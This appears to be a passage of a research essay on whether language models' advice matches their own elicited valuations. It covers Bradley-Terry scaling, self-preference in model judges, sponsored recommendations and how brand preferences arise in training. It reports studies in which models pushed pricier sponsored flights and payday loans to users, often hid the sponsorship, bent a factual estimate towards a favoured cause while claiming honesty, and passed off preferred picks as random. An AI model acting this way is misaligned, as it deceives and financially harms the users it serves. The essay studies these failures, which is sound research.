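According to UA.News' *AI mostly recommends expensive branded drugs*, the models changed their recommendations when the researchers asked for cheaper or generic drugs, but their choices remained concentrated on a few products. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that such instructions only partly solved the problems. Concentration alone doesn't show whether the instructions failed, so the test should check whether the product a model recommends is the cheapest equivalent.

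### Models judging text by models

Language models also judge text, and they may favour their own writing (*self-preference*) or that of other models. Either tendency can distort product advice too, since many sellers now use models to write the descriptions.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI–AI Bias*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) asked models to choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films. A person had described one item in each pair and a language model had described the other. The models tended to choose the item described by a model, and did so more often than human judges. The comparison with humans helps separate bias from clarity, because if model-written descriptions are preferred for being clearer, people should prefer them too. But people's choices aren't a measure of quality, so the gap doesn't establish which group judged the descriptions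 better.

A model's real assessment is easier to tell from bias when the questions have correct answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, and found that much of capable models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were more often right. Models still tended to favour their own answers when these were wrong, but did so less when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before judging.

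In an invented example, a model compares its own answers with a rival's on 200 mathematics problems, and exactly one of the two answers to each problem is correct.

| Correct answer | Problems | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 140 | 133 | 7 |
| The rival's | 60 | 27 | 33 |

The model picks its own answer in 160 of 200 cases (80%). A perfect judge would pick it in 140, so most of the apparent favouritism is deserved. But the model chooses wrongly in 45% of the cases where the rival is right, compared with 5% of the cases where its own answer is right.

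Even the 45% overstates self-preference, because the model failed to solve those 60 problems and may not know enough to recognise the correct answer. The tester could estimate the effect of difficulty by giving the same 60 pairs to another model that also failed to solve the problems but wrote neither answer. If that model picks the wrong answer in 30% of cases, only the other 15 percentage points suggest self-preference. The two models should have similar ability and see each pair in both orders.

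Researchers who use models to write test materials need to guard against the same problem. Tang and colleagues wrote their altered options with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left that model out of the test. Rozado used 13 of his 22 models to write the CVs, so some models may have judged their own work. Judging their own work wouldn't create the preference for women's names, because each CV appeared once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

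## Comparing advice with the model's separately elicited valuation

A fixed-choice test works only when the prompt contains everything that matters to the choice. Someone who asks which field to study doesn't provide all of that information, and often nobody has recorded the outcomes that would settle the question. A tester can still compare the advice with the model's own valuations. In the earlier example of three advisers, this comparison identified the one who valued statistics above AI but recommended AI first.

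The *ranking-gap test* takes four steps:

1. Ask the model to value the options on one stated measure, in fresh conversations that don't mention a user, a recommendation or a sponsor.
2. Turn the answers into a scale of worth.
3. Work out the ranking that the scale predicts.
4. Ask for advice on the same measure in other conversations, and compare it with the prediction.

To rank options by starting pay, the tester only has to sort the model's figures. Other measures, such as how interesting a field is, have no natural unit. For these, the tester can ask the model to choose between two options at a time, and can then calculate a scale from its choices.

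### From pairwise choices to a scale

The usual formula, the *Bradley-Terry model*, gives each option a value $u$ and predicts how often option $i$ beats option $j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

If a model values two options equally, it should pick each about half the time, and the larger the difference in value, the more often it should pick the one it values more. In a hypothetical example with invented results, a tester asks a model 100 times about each pair of three fields, listing each field first in half of that pair's trials.

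| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Statistics against AI | 60 to 40 |
| AI against civil engineering | 80 to 20 |
| Statistics against civil engineering | 86 to 14 |

The formula uses only differences, so we can set civil engineering at 0. AI beats it by 4 to 1, which puts AI at $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Statistics beats AI by 3 to 2, so it is $\ln 1.5$ higher, at 1.79.

The remaining pair tests the scale. The odds multiply, so statistics should beat civil engineering by $1.5 \times 4 = 6$ to 1, or 86% of the time, and it does. If civil engineering had beaten statistics, the choices would have formed a cycle, and no scale could have described them. With more options, a computer fits all the values at once, and the tester leaves some pairs out of the fit to check how well the scale predicts them.

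The scale ranks statistics first, AI second and civil engineering third. If the model picks a single best field with the same randomness as in the pairs, each field's share of answers is proportional to $e^u$, which is 6 for statistics, 4 for AI and 1 for civil engineering. AI should then come first in 4/11 of answers, or 36%. If the model always picked the field it values most, AI would never come first. A model that recommends AI first in 90% of answers does so more often than either assumption predicts.

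A consistent choice, like a near-certain recommendation, doesn't imply a large difference in worth. A gap on the fitted scale may therefore correspond to a very small loss for the user, and the tester needs the dollar estimates to measure that loss.

The scale also has no natural zero. *Social Priors* (2026), which measures models' preferences between tasks, sets one by letting the model opt out and assigning that choice a value of zero. A tester can likewise include "none of these" in the pairs to find options that the model values below doing nothing.

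Choices can also produce values in money if the options have prices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They fitted a formula of the same family, with a coefficient $\beta$ for each feature. In such a model, the implied willingness to pay for feature $k$ is

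$$\mathrm{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

If a harbour view adds 0.5 to a room's value and each extra 100 Hong Kong dollars subtracts 0.25, the view is worth 200 Hong Kong dollars. (These coefficients are invented.)

### Is the valuation stable enough?

Not every model has valuations that can serve as a reference. Reusens and colleagues dropped four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, because of problems such as always choosing the first room whatever its features, or apparently preferring higher prices. The estimates for the three larger models they kept made economic sense but changed with the description of the user. They rose when the user was described as a business traveller whose company paid for everything and fell when the user was described as a student on a budget. Those shifts are reasonable in an assistant, but they mean a valuation elicited for one user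 can't serve as the reference for advice to another.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how the method of asking affects the mismatch between the values models endorse and the choices they make. They criticise the common practice of forcing a choice between two options. A model with no preference still has to pick one, and the tester may record that pick as a preference. Offering "no difference" as an answer helps avoid this.

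Framing can also change a model's preferences. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, but chose less equal splits when the social context was hidden.

Even a numerical estimate can shift when something depends on it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots all living giraffes have, adding that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one example, the good cause would receive the donation if Claude Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million through 48 and 41 million to 36 million, while the model repeatedly claims to be honest. A model that has just recommended AI could similarly adjust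 its salary estimates to support that recommendation. The valuation must therefore come from a conversation in which nothing depends on it.

A tester can check stability by asking for the valuations in many wordings. Suppose that, over 20 wordings, a model puts pay in statistics an average of 4,000 dollars above pay in AI, with a standard deviation of 6,000 dollars. The standard error of the average difference is then about 1,300 dollars, so the model does value statistics more highly overall. If the standard deviation were 20,000 dollars, the standard error would be about 4,500, and the tester couldn't draw any conclusion about a gap from the valuations.

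If the differences follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the individual wordings would put AI ahead even in the stable case. A tester who compared one valuation with one ranking would therefore often find a mismatch, even if the model's advice always followed its average valuation.

For longer lists, one can count the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. Five fields form ten pairs. Suppose the advice and the valuations disagree on four pairs, while two separate batches of valuations disagree on only one. The advice then differs from the valuations by three more pairs than the valuations differ from each other. If the advice moved AI from last place to first, that would reverse four pairs in AI's favour and suggest a tilt towards AI, but four scattered reversals would not.

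### A sponsored flight at almost twice the price

Advertising gives a model a known reason to recommend something other than the best option. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The instructions presented the company's interest in sponsored flights as a suggestion rather than an order, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

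Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time. The users' jobs and circumstances hinted at their income, and most models recommended the sponsored flight less often to poorer users. Only eight models recommended it to these users more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast still did so 80% of the time and Qwen-3 Next 70%, compared with 27% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

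Reasoning before the answer widened the difference between the two groups. It raised the rate for richer users by an average of 17.5 percentage points. For poorer users the rate fell by 9 points, which is within the margin of error of 10.5 points.

Co-author Ryan Liu gave different figures in an interview with Yashee for the Indian Express. He said that in one setting, Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored option to 74% of high-income users and 27% of low-income users. The April version of the paper gives 27% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so Liu may have mixed up the two models or meant another experiment.

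In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Wu and colleagues recorded how often the model brought up the sponsored alternative and how often it then described that alternative more favourably than the flight the user wanted. The table shows results for four models with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Brought it up: poorer / richer users | Described it more favourably: poorer / richer users |
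|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% / 100% | 93% / 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% / 93% | 18% / 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% / 93% | 3% / 34% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 55% / 31% | 55% / 77% |

Qwen-3 Next brought up the sponsored flight more often with poorer users, so richer users don't always get the worse treatment.

### The baseline without a sponsor

A rate of 83% doesn't show how much the sponsorship changed the model's advice. Even without a sponsor, a model might recommend the more expensive flight fairly often, perhaps because it tends to favour the airline or treats a high price as a sign of quality. Deleting only the sponsorship instruction shows what the model would recommend on its own, which is the closest thing to its assessment of which flight suits the user. As with the cues in fixed-choice tests, the sponsorship accounts only for the rise above this baseline. If a model recommends the more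 expensive flight in 60% of cases without the instruction and 83% with it, the model must have some other reason to favour that flight.

Each group of users needs its own baseline. Suppose a model recommends the more expensive flight to 70% of richer users and 30% of poorer users when that flight is sponsored, and to 45% and 5% when it isn't. Sponsorship adds 25 points for both groups. The 40-point difference between the groups exists without sponsorship, like the wealth effects that other researchers found in unsponsored catalogues.

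The main results in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* don't include a run without the instruction. Wu and colleagues did try two other wordings of it and found no significant change, but every version still asked the models to consider the sponsor. They also varied the user's wealth $w$ and the commission rate $r$ and fitted the formula

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n-c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r c_s\right)$$

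where $c_s$ and $c_n$ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a score into a probability. The weight $\beta$ measures how much the model responds to the cost to the user, and $\gamma$ how much it responds to the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's cost, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. Some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate.

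The remaining term, $\alpha$, describes how readily a model recommends the sponsored flight when the commission is zero and the price difference is trivial for the user. The prompt still labels one flight as sponsored, which alone could influence the model, so $\alpha$ may not be the missing baseline.

The second experiment has a partial substitute for a separate valuation. Wu and colleagues shuffled which airlines were sponsors, so an assistant that described the flights fairly would favour the sponsored one at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of the answers that mentioned it, and a preference for particular airlines can't explain this because the sponsors were shuffled. GPT-5.1's rate for richer users was 43%. This is below half but doesn't show that the model was fair, because the sponsored flight was almost twice the price and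 a fair assistant would favour it much less than half the time.

### Were the models only following instructions?

If sponsorship changes which flight a model lists first, and nothing about the flights has changed, the user can't read the order as the model's assessment. This is true even if the model is only following instructions, which the company deploying it is allowed to give. The models can fairly be defended as obedient rather than confused about the flights' value, just as a shop assistant can promote the house brand while knowing what it is worth. The results are therefore no evidence that these models favour expensive flights when nobody pays for the recommendation.

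Some of the results are also hard to explain as obedience. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often in over 90% of cases.

Promoting a flight doesn't require hiding who paid for the promotion, either. When models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to say it was sponsored 65% of the time on average in the April version, and 55% in the accepted version, according to Portfolio. A user who doesn't know about the sponsorship has no reason to discount the recommendation. (The adverts in ChatGPT currently appear outside the model's answer, so these figures don't describe that service.)

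Another reply is that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, because travellers also care about departure times and comfort, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But the flights they list from New York to Mumbai are all one-stop economy flights with similar schedules. Lufthansa's is an hour shorter than Qantas's, and some travellers would pay more for that, but few would pay almost double.

Taste can't explain a recommendation for the more expensive sponsored flight when the user can afford only the cheaper one. Models still recommended the sponsored flight 21.4% of the time on average, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 82.3% of the time. These results are better evidence of a disservice to the user than the 83% figure, because she can't buy the recommended flight. They could also come from a failure to check the price against her funds, which could be tested by repeating the run without the sponsor.

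### Payday loans

Wu and colleagues also told models to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, to a user in serious financial trouble. Nine of the ten models in the published results recommended the loans at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of answers.

The instruction was to promote the lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit", so a model that believed the loans would harm the user could have complied without mentioning them. The models that recommended the loans therefore either believed the loans would help or ignored the condition.

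Liu told Yashee that the models recommended the loans despite knowing how dangerous they are. If they did know, that would be a clear ranking gap. Liu's claim is plausible because warnings about payday loans are common in the text models learn from. But the experiment counted recommendations and didn't separately ask the models to assess the loans, so it doesn't establish what they knew about this borrower's case.

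A tester could check whether the advice matches the model's valuation by describing the same borrower in a fresh conversation, without a sponsor, and having the model choose between pairs of options, such as a payday loan, a repayment plan with the creditor, a credit union loan and no new loan. If the model ranks the payday loan below "no new loan" here but recommends it when a lender pays, the advice contradicts its valuation. If it ranks the payday loan above "no new loan" even without a sponsor, the advice matches the valuation, and the valuation itself is at fault.

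### Do elicited preferences predict behaviour?

The ranking-gap test assumes that a valuation elicited in one conversation affects what the model does in another. Zhou and Ackerman tested a demanding version of this assumption in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and public policies. In the first three areas, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in particular groups. They fitted a scale to the choices for each model and area, 28 in all. The scales correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and each predicted at least 88.9%.

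The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own scale in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the promise. Zhou and Ackerman compared several other pairs of prompts in the same way.

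| Prompt tested | Compared with | Share of wins (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model prefers | Outcome it likes less | 51.2% (48.7% to 53.6%) |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% (71.8% to 81.8%) |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1% to 65.7%) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7% to 45.3%) |

Offering a preferred outcome made no detectable difference to how well the models wrote, although they could write better when asked to and the judges could detect the improvement. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the models didn't simply ignore what the competition would fund. So a scale can predict a model's choices almost perfectly without predicting how well the model works for the outcomes it prefers.

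This is less damaging to the ranking-gap test than it may seem. We wouldn't expect a good translator to work less carefully because she prefers a different charity to the one she is working for. Ranking options for a user also resembles choosing between pairs of them much more than writing a grant summary does.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' preferences carry over to other tasks. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' advice on donations and their refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

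Betley and colleagues found that a model's preferences can influence its choices even when they shouldn't. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, and mostly presented the picks as random. The bias remained even when the models had a clock they could use to choose randomly.

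*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), however, found that separately measured preferences didn't consistently predict how models played games. The paper used 15 standard tests to measure models' concern for their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, then had the models play three games in which these aims conflict, such as sharing a limited resource. A formula fitted to one game did help to predict play in the others.

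A player's moves also depend on what it expects others to do and how far ahead it plans, so Abels and colleagues estimate these factors along with its preferences. Their formula also allows for lapses, in which the choice is unrelated to the player's values. Lapses occur in advice too, but they are easy to distinguish from a systematic bias. If a model picks its first choice at random from five fields in 10% of answers, these lapses put AI first in only 2% of all answers.

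These studies suggest that elicited preferences predict other choices better than they predict effort, and that they predict best when the task used to elicit them resembles the task being predicted. A tester should therefore use the same options and measure for the valuation and the advice, and change only whether the model is making a recommendation.

### Estimates alone don't determine a decision

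A model's advice can depart from its estimates for a good reason. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to estimate the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

Suppose a model puts the probability at 20% but diagnoses the disease anyway. Let $c_{FN}$ be the loss from missing the disease and $c_{FP}$ the loss from a false alarm. Ruling the disease out has an expected loss of $0.2\,c_{FN}$, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of $0.8\,c_{FP}$. The diagnosis makes sense if missing the disease is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues calculated which losses best explained each model's decisions, then checked how often the decisions fitted those losses and the model's own probabilities. The models were fairly,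 but far from perfectly, consistent.

A model might have a benefit other than pay in mind, such as job security, like the adviser who put AI first despite its lower pay. Asking the model how it weighed pay against security probably won't settle this, because all the models Yamin and colleagues tested described their own costs poorly. The request for advice should therefore name the measure to use for ranking the options.

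### Two readings of a mismatch

If the measure is the same, the valuations are stable, and the model still recommends AI above fields it values more, something may be skewing the advice toward AI despite the model's assessment. Alternatively, the elicited valuation may never have guided the advice. In that case, the model produces salary figures and ranked lists separately, and neither is a distortion of the other.

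The options other than AI can help to separate these readings. If the model's valuations guide its advice in general, they should predict how it ranks medicine, law and economics. The following design is a proposal, and its results are invented. For every pair of fields, the tester checks whether the model gives the higher rank to the field it values more, which would happen in 50% of pairs by chance.

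| Pairs without AI | Pairs with AI | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 90% | The advice follows the valuations |
| 92% | 45%, and most errors favour AI | The advice is skewed towards AI |
| 52% | 51%, and errors go both ways | The valuations don't guide the advice |
| 52% | 20%, and most errors favour AI | The valuations don't guide the advice, and AI is a default |

Only the second row supports the claim that the model has one assessment of the options but gives advice that favours AI more than that assessment does. In the last row, the advice also ranks AI higher than the model's own figures justify, but those figures poorly predict any of its recommendations.

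Another check is to include the model's own estimates in the request for advice. Yamin and colleagues did this in one condition, adding the probability the model had given in a separate conversation to the request for a diagnosis. For fields of study, the tester would add the model's salary estimates and ask it to rank the fields by pay. If the model still ranks AI first in nearly every answer when its estimates put statistics ahead, a failure to recall them can't fully explain the ranking, and the result is strong evidence that the advice is skewed.

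If the ranking changes to match the figures, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not have used its estimates before, or it may have dropped a bias that would have been obvious next to the figures. In either case, the remedy is to ask for the figures first, in a separate conversation, and then have the model rank the options by them.

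## Tracing where a preference comes from

A ranking gap shows that a model recommends an option more than its own estimates support, but it doesn't show why. The cause may lie in the model's training, which usually has several stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. In *preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of answers to produce the kind that people or other models rated higher.

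A preference for AI could enter at any stage of training. The pretraining text includes salary surveys, which may have given the model evidence that AI jobs pay well. It also includes many articles that mention AI without useful information about pay, and these may only make AI easier to recall. Later, raters may have preferred answers that sounded forward-looking. Knowing the source of the preference helps developers decide what to change and helps users predict where the model will go wrong. For example, a preference based on frequent mention will serve users badly when a good option is new or obscure.

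Where an estimate comes from doesn't determine whether it is accurate. Suppose a model estimates pay in AI at 90,000 dollars only because it learned from enthusiastic articles. If pay records also show 90,000, the estimate is right. A model that learned from a careful survey will be wrong if pay has fallen since.

### Frequency of mention

Few companies publish their pretraining text, so researchers usually can't count how often it mentions something. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models whose training text of 7.4 trillion tokens is public. They counted how often the text mentions 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They also had two OLMo models pick the more popular name in each of many pairs, and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into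 a popularity scale. For the larger model, the rank correlation between this scale and the number of mentions averaged 0.795, where 1 means that both put the names in the same order.

That figure overstates the link among similar names. For each type, the researchers selected the 200 most mentioned and the 200 least mentioned names in their sample, and the two groups are easy to tell apart. The correlation was 0.509 among the most mentioned names alone and 0.308 among the least mentioned.

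Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow mentions more closely than they follow real popularity, measured by Wikipedia page visits. The correlations they report don't quite establish this, because they compare mentions with page visits and mentions with the models' judgements, but not the judgements with page visits.

Counting mentions is a sensible way to judge an option's popularity, but not its quality or truth. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models answering multiple-choice questions tend to pick popular options over less popular correct ones.

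According to *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), the biggest brands would get a larger share of recommendations than their size warrants if frequency alone decided which brands models recommend. But *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models, given only a product category, often left out large, established brands. Some of these brands appeared once the prompt described what the buyer needed. More specific questions showed that a model could have detailed information about a brand and still rarely recommend it, so something besides ease of recall must affect the choice.

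### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) separated recall from recommendation by changing the verb in the question. He tested 102 models on 42 brand categories, such as running shoes. In separate prompts, he asked each model to name a brand, to choose one and to recommend one. In a fourth version, the model gave recommendations and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

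| Request | Answers matching the brand the model usually names | Categories (out of 42) where the most common answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 31% | 26 |

The models mostly named market leaders but picked smaller brands with a specialist following. They picked Brooks over Nike, Firefox over Chrome and Singapore Airlines over Delta. These answers probably come from training rather than from web searches. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search, it didn't search in any of the 42 categories. It still picked a brand other than the usually named one in 25 of the 26 categories where the models as a group did so.

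The last version of the question also shows that first place in a list can be a poor guide to a model's choice. When a list included the brand the model usually named, that brand came first 60% of the time, but the model picked it only 37% of the time. The prompt hadn't asked for a ranking, so the order may partly reflect which brands the model recalled first. Anyone who counts first places should ask for the options in order of merit.

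The switch from Nike to Brooks isn't a ranking gap, because naming a brand doesn't involve valuing it. A runner may think of Nike first and still consider Brooks the better shoe. Parikh didn't compare the picks with any record of quality, so we can't tell from the study whether they are good advice. Singapore Airlines may offer excellent service, but recommending it wouldn't help someone flying from Denver to Chicago.

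The companies' models mostly share this preference, except when they recommend AI assistants. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of those recommendations, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Google's models, however, recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did.

### The training stage at which the pick changes

To find out when models acquire these preferences, Parikh used three open models whose developer released a copy after every training stage. Each copy got the same list of three brands: the one the 102 models usually named, the one they usually picked, and a third that they recommended. He started the reply with "I'd pick" and read the probability of each brand, using both list orders. The table shows how often each copy would choose the picked brand over the named one in the 26 categories where the two differ.

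| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference optimisation (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

For all three models, the preference stage used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the better-rated answer in each pair relative to the other. A final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its own answers, left the picks roughly unchanged.

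DPO strengthened an association that the pretrained model already had. A pretrained model can't follow a request for advice, but it can complete a sentence. Tulu's pretrained model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, but it completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. People who write advice about browsers may well favour Firefox for good reasons, so the model's recommendation could rest partly on experience recorded in the pretraining text.

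The timing is less certain than the table suggests. Parikh also tested OLMo 3 7B on lists the model wrote itself. At DPO, the probability of the picked brand rose from 37% to 51%, but its share of sampled answers rose only from 34% to 36%. That share then rose to 42% after reinforcement learning. For OLMo 3.1 32B, direct recommendations had already shifted at supervised fine-tuning. The three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe, so the commercial models may have acquired the same preference in another way.

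Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, seem to contradict this account, but the studies differ more in how they describe the changes they measured than in the numbers. Bhatia and colleagues traced models' stances on topics such as immigration and found that supervised fine-tuning mostly set them. In one model, it raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points. Preference optimisation usually changed little, which they attribute to the preferred and rejected answers expressing nearly the same stances. But the DPO changes they call minimal reach 13 points, slightly more than the shift in Tulu's brand picks, though the two scales aren't directly comparable.

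A more direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning is to swap instruction data between models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models and fine-tuned each one separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when a survival rate is restated as a death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that pretraining shaped the biases more than the instruction data did. The two pretrained models differed in size and design as well as in their pretraining text, so the text may not be the whole cause.

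The same swap could help explain why some models often recommend AI. A researcher would take one pretrained model that often recommends AI and one that rarely does, train each on both sets of preference data, and check whether the recommendations follow the pretrained model or the data.

### A preference with almost no examples

The OLMo models can't have learned to pick Brooks from many explicit comparisons of running shoes. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used in DPO for requests for advice in the 26 categories. Three of the better-rated answers named the models' pick first, and so did one of the worse-rated answers. Preferences for things other than brands also shifted during training. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

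Parikh suspects that models acquire these preferences from the models that rate the answers in their training data. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data, so he tested categories where GPT-4o and the pretrained Tulu model favoured different brands. DPO shifted Tulu's recommendations 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand (90% interval 2 to 14).

This is weak evidence about the judge. GPT-4o probably recommends many of the same brands as the other models, so the 8 points may largely be the 11-point shift measured again. He also had to use a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. Half of the OLMo models' pairs involved no judge and treated an answer from Qwen 3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model, yet DPO didn't detectably move the OLMo models towards Qwen's brands. To test the explanation properly, a researcher could have two judges with different favourite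 brands rate the same pairs, train one copy of a model on each set of ratings, and compare the copies' picks.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that preferences can pass between models through unrelated material. They trained models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in known proportions. They then trained smaller models on these models' answers to other tasks, and the smaller models acquired the same leanings even though their training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

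Liu and colleagues also found that training exaggerates an imbalance in the data. On questions the training had covered, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. This remained true when the researchers used the model's full probabilities, so it wasn't only an effect of always picking the most likely answer. The exaggeration was much smaller when the models reasoned before answering. A strong preference in a trained model may therefore come from a modest majority in its training data.

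The training stage also matters for removing a preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data brought the models back to an even split, but DPO on balanced data changed their preference little.

### The words "best" and "right now"

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might favour AI, but didn't test any of them. The training text associates AI with growth, instructions tell the models that they are AI assistants, and raters may reward answers that sound ambitious. Text written by models also ends up in later training data, which could reinforce the pattern.

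They cite *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* (2026), an anonymous paper under review, on the origin of the recommendations. The only result they report from it is that models recommend AI more often when a question contains a superlative such as "best" or a reference to the present such as "right now". They don't give the size of the effect.

This result limits what their own recommendation test can show, because all 100 prompts contain both features. AI's 75% inclusion rate might be lower for a plainer request, such as "Suggest five subjects to study".

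A researcher could separate the two features by writing four versions of each question: one with both features, one with neither, and two with only one each. If "right now" raises AI's share, the change may be reasonable for startup ideas, where timing matters a lot. It's harder to justify for a degree, which the student will use for decades.

### Distances between words inside a model

The January version of the same study also looked for a preference inside the models. A model represents a word or phrase as a *vector*, a long list of numbers. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction:

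$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In 12 open-weight models, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the names of 14 academic fields with ten positive phrases ("The top scholarly domain"), ten negative ones ("The most useless course of study") and ten neutral ones ("A field of study"). They then ranked the fields by similarity. Here are the average ranks for five of the fields, where 1 is closest.

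| Field | Positive phrases | Negative phrases | Neutral phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.92 |
| Earth science | 3.00 | 3.42 | 2.92 |
| Computer science | 3.42 | 3.50 | 3.42 |
| Statistics | 11.75 | 12.00 | 11.75 |
| Physics | 13.42 | 13.25 | 13.17 |

In the models' vectors, AI was the closest field to all three kinds of phrase, and its average rank was slightly better for negative phrases than for positive ones. If the vectors expressed approval of AI, it should have been close to the positive phrases and far from the negative ones. Across all 14 fields, changing the kind of phrase moved the average rank by at most 0.58 places. The researchers read these results as a sign that AI is central to how the models represent academic fields, which is compatible with any opinion of AI.

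Even centrality is hard to infer from these similarities, for two reasons that Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledged. The vectors in a language model often share a large common component (*anisotropy*), which makes unrelated phrases look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) share a large first number, so their cosine similarity is 0.98 even though their second numbers are opposite. Some vectors are also close to many others regardless of meaning (*hubness*), and the vector for AI may be one of them.

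The similarities may also partly reflect the length of the fields' names. The six closest fields were AI, earth science, computer science and three kinds of engineering. The other eight, such as physics and literature, all have one-word names. If the test spelled out "artificial intelligence", every two-word name ranked above every one-word name, and the phrases were all longer than one word. Length could explain why physics was further than earth science from "A scientific field", which is otherwise odd.

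The revised version omits the test. A better test would include two-word names such as "marine biology" and "applied physics", and would subtract each field's similarity to the negative phrases from its similarity to the positive ones. The subtraction would mostly cancel whatever makes a field's vector close to every phrase. A researcher would still have to alter the vectors and see whether the recommendations change, because a model may not use these similarities when it gives advice.
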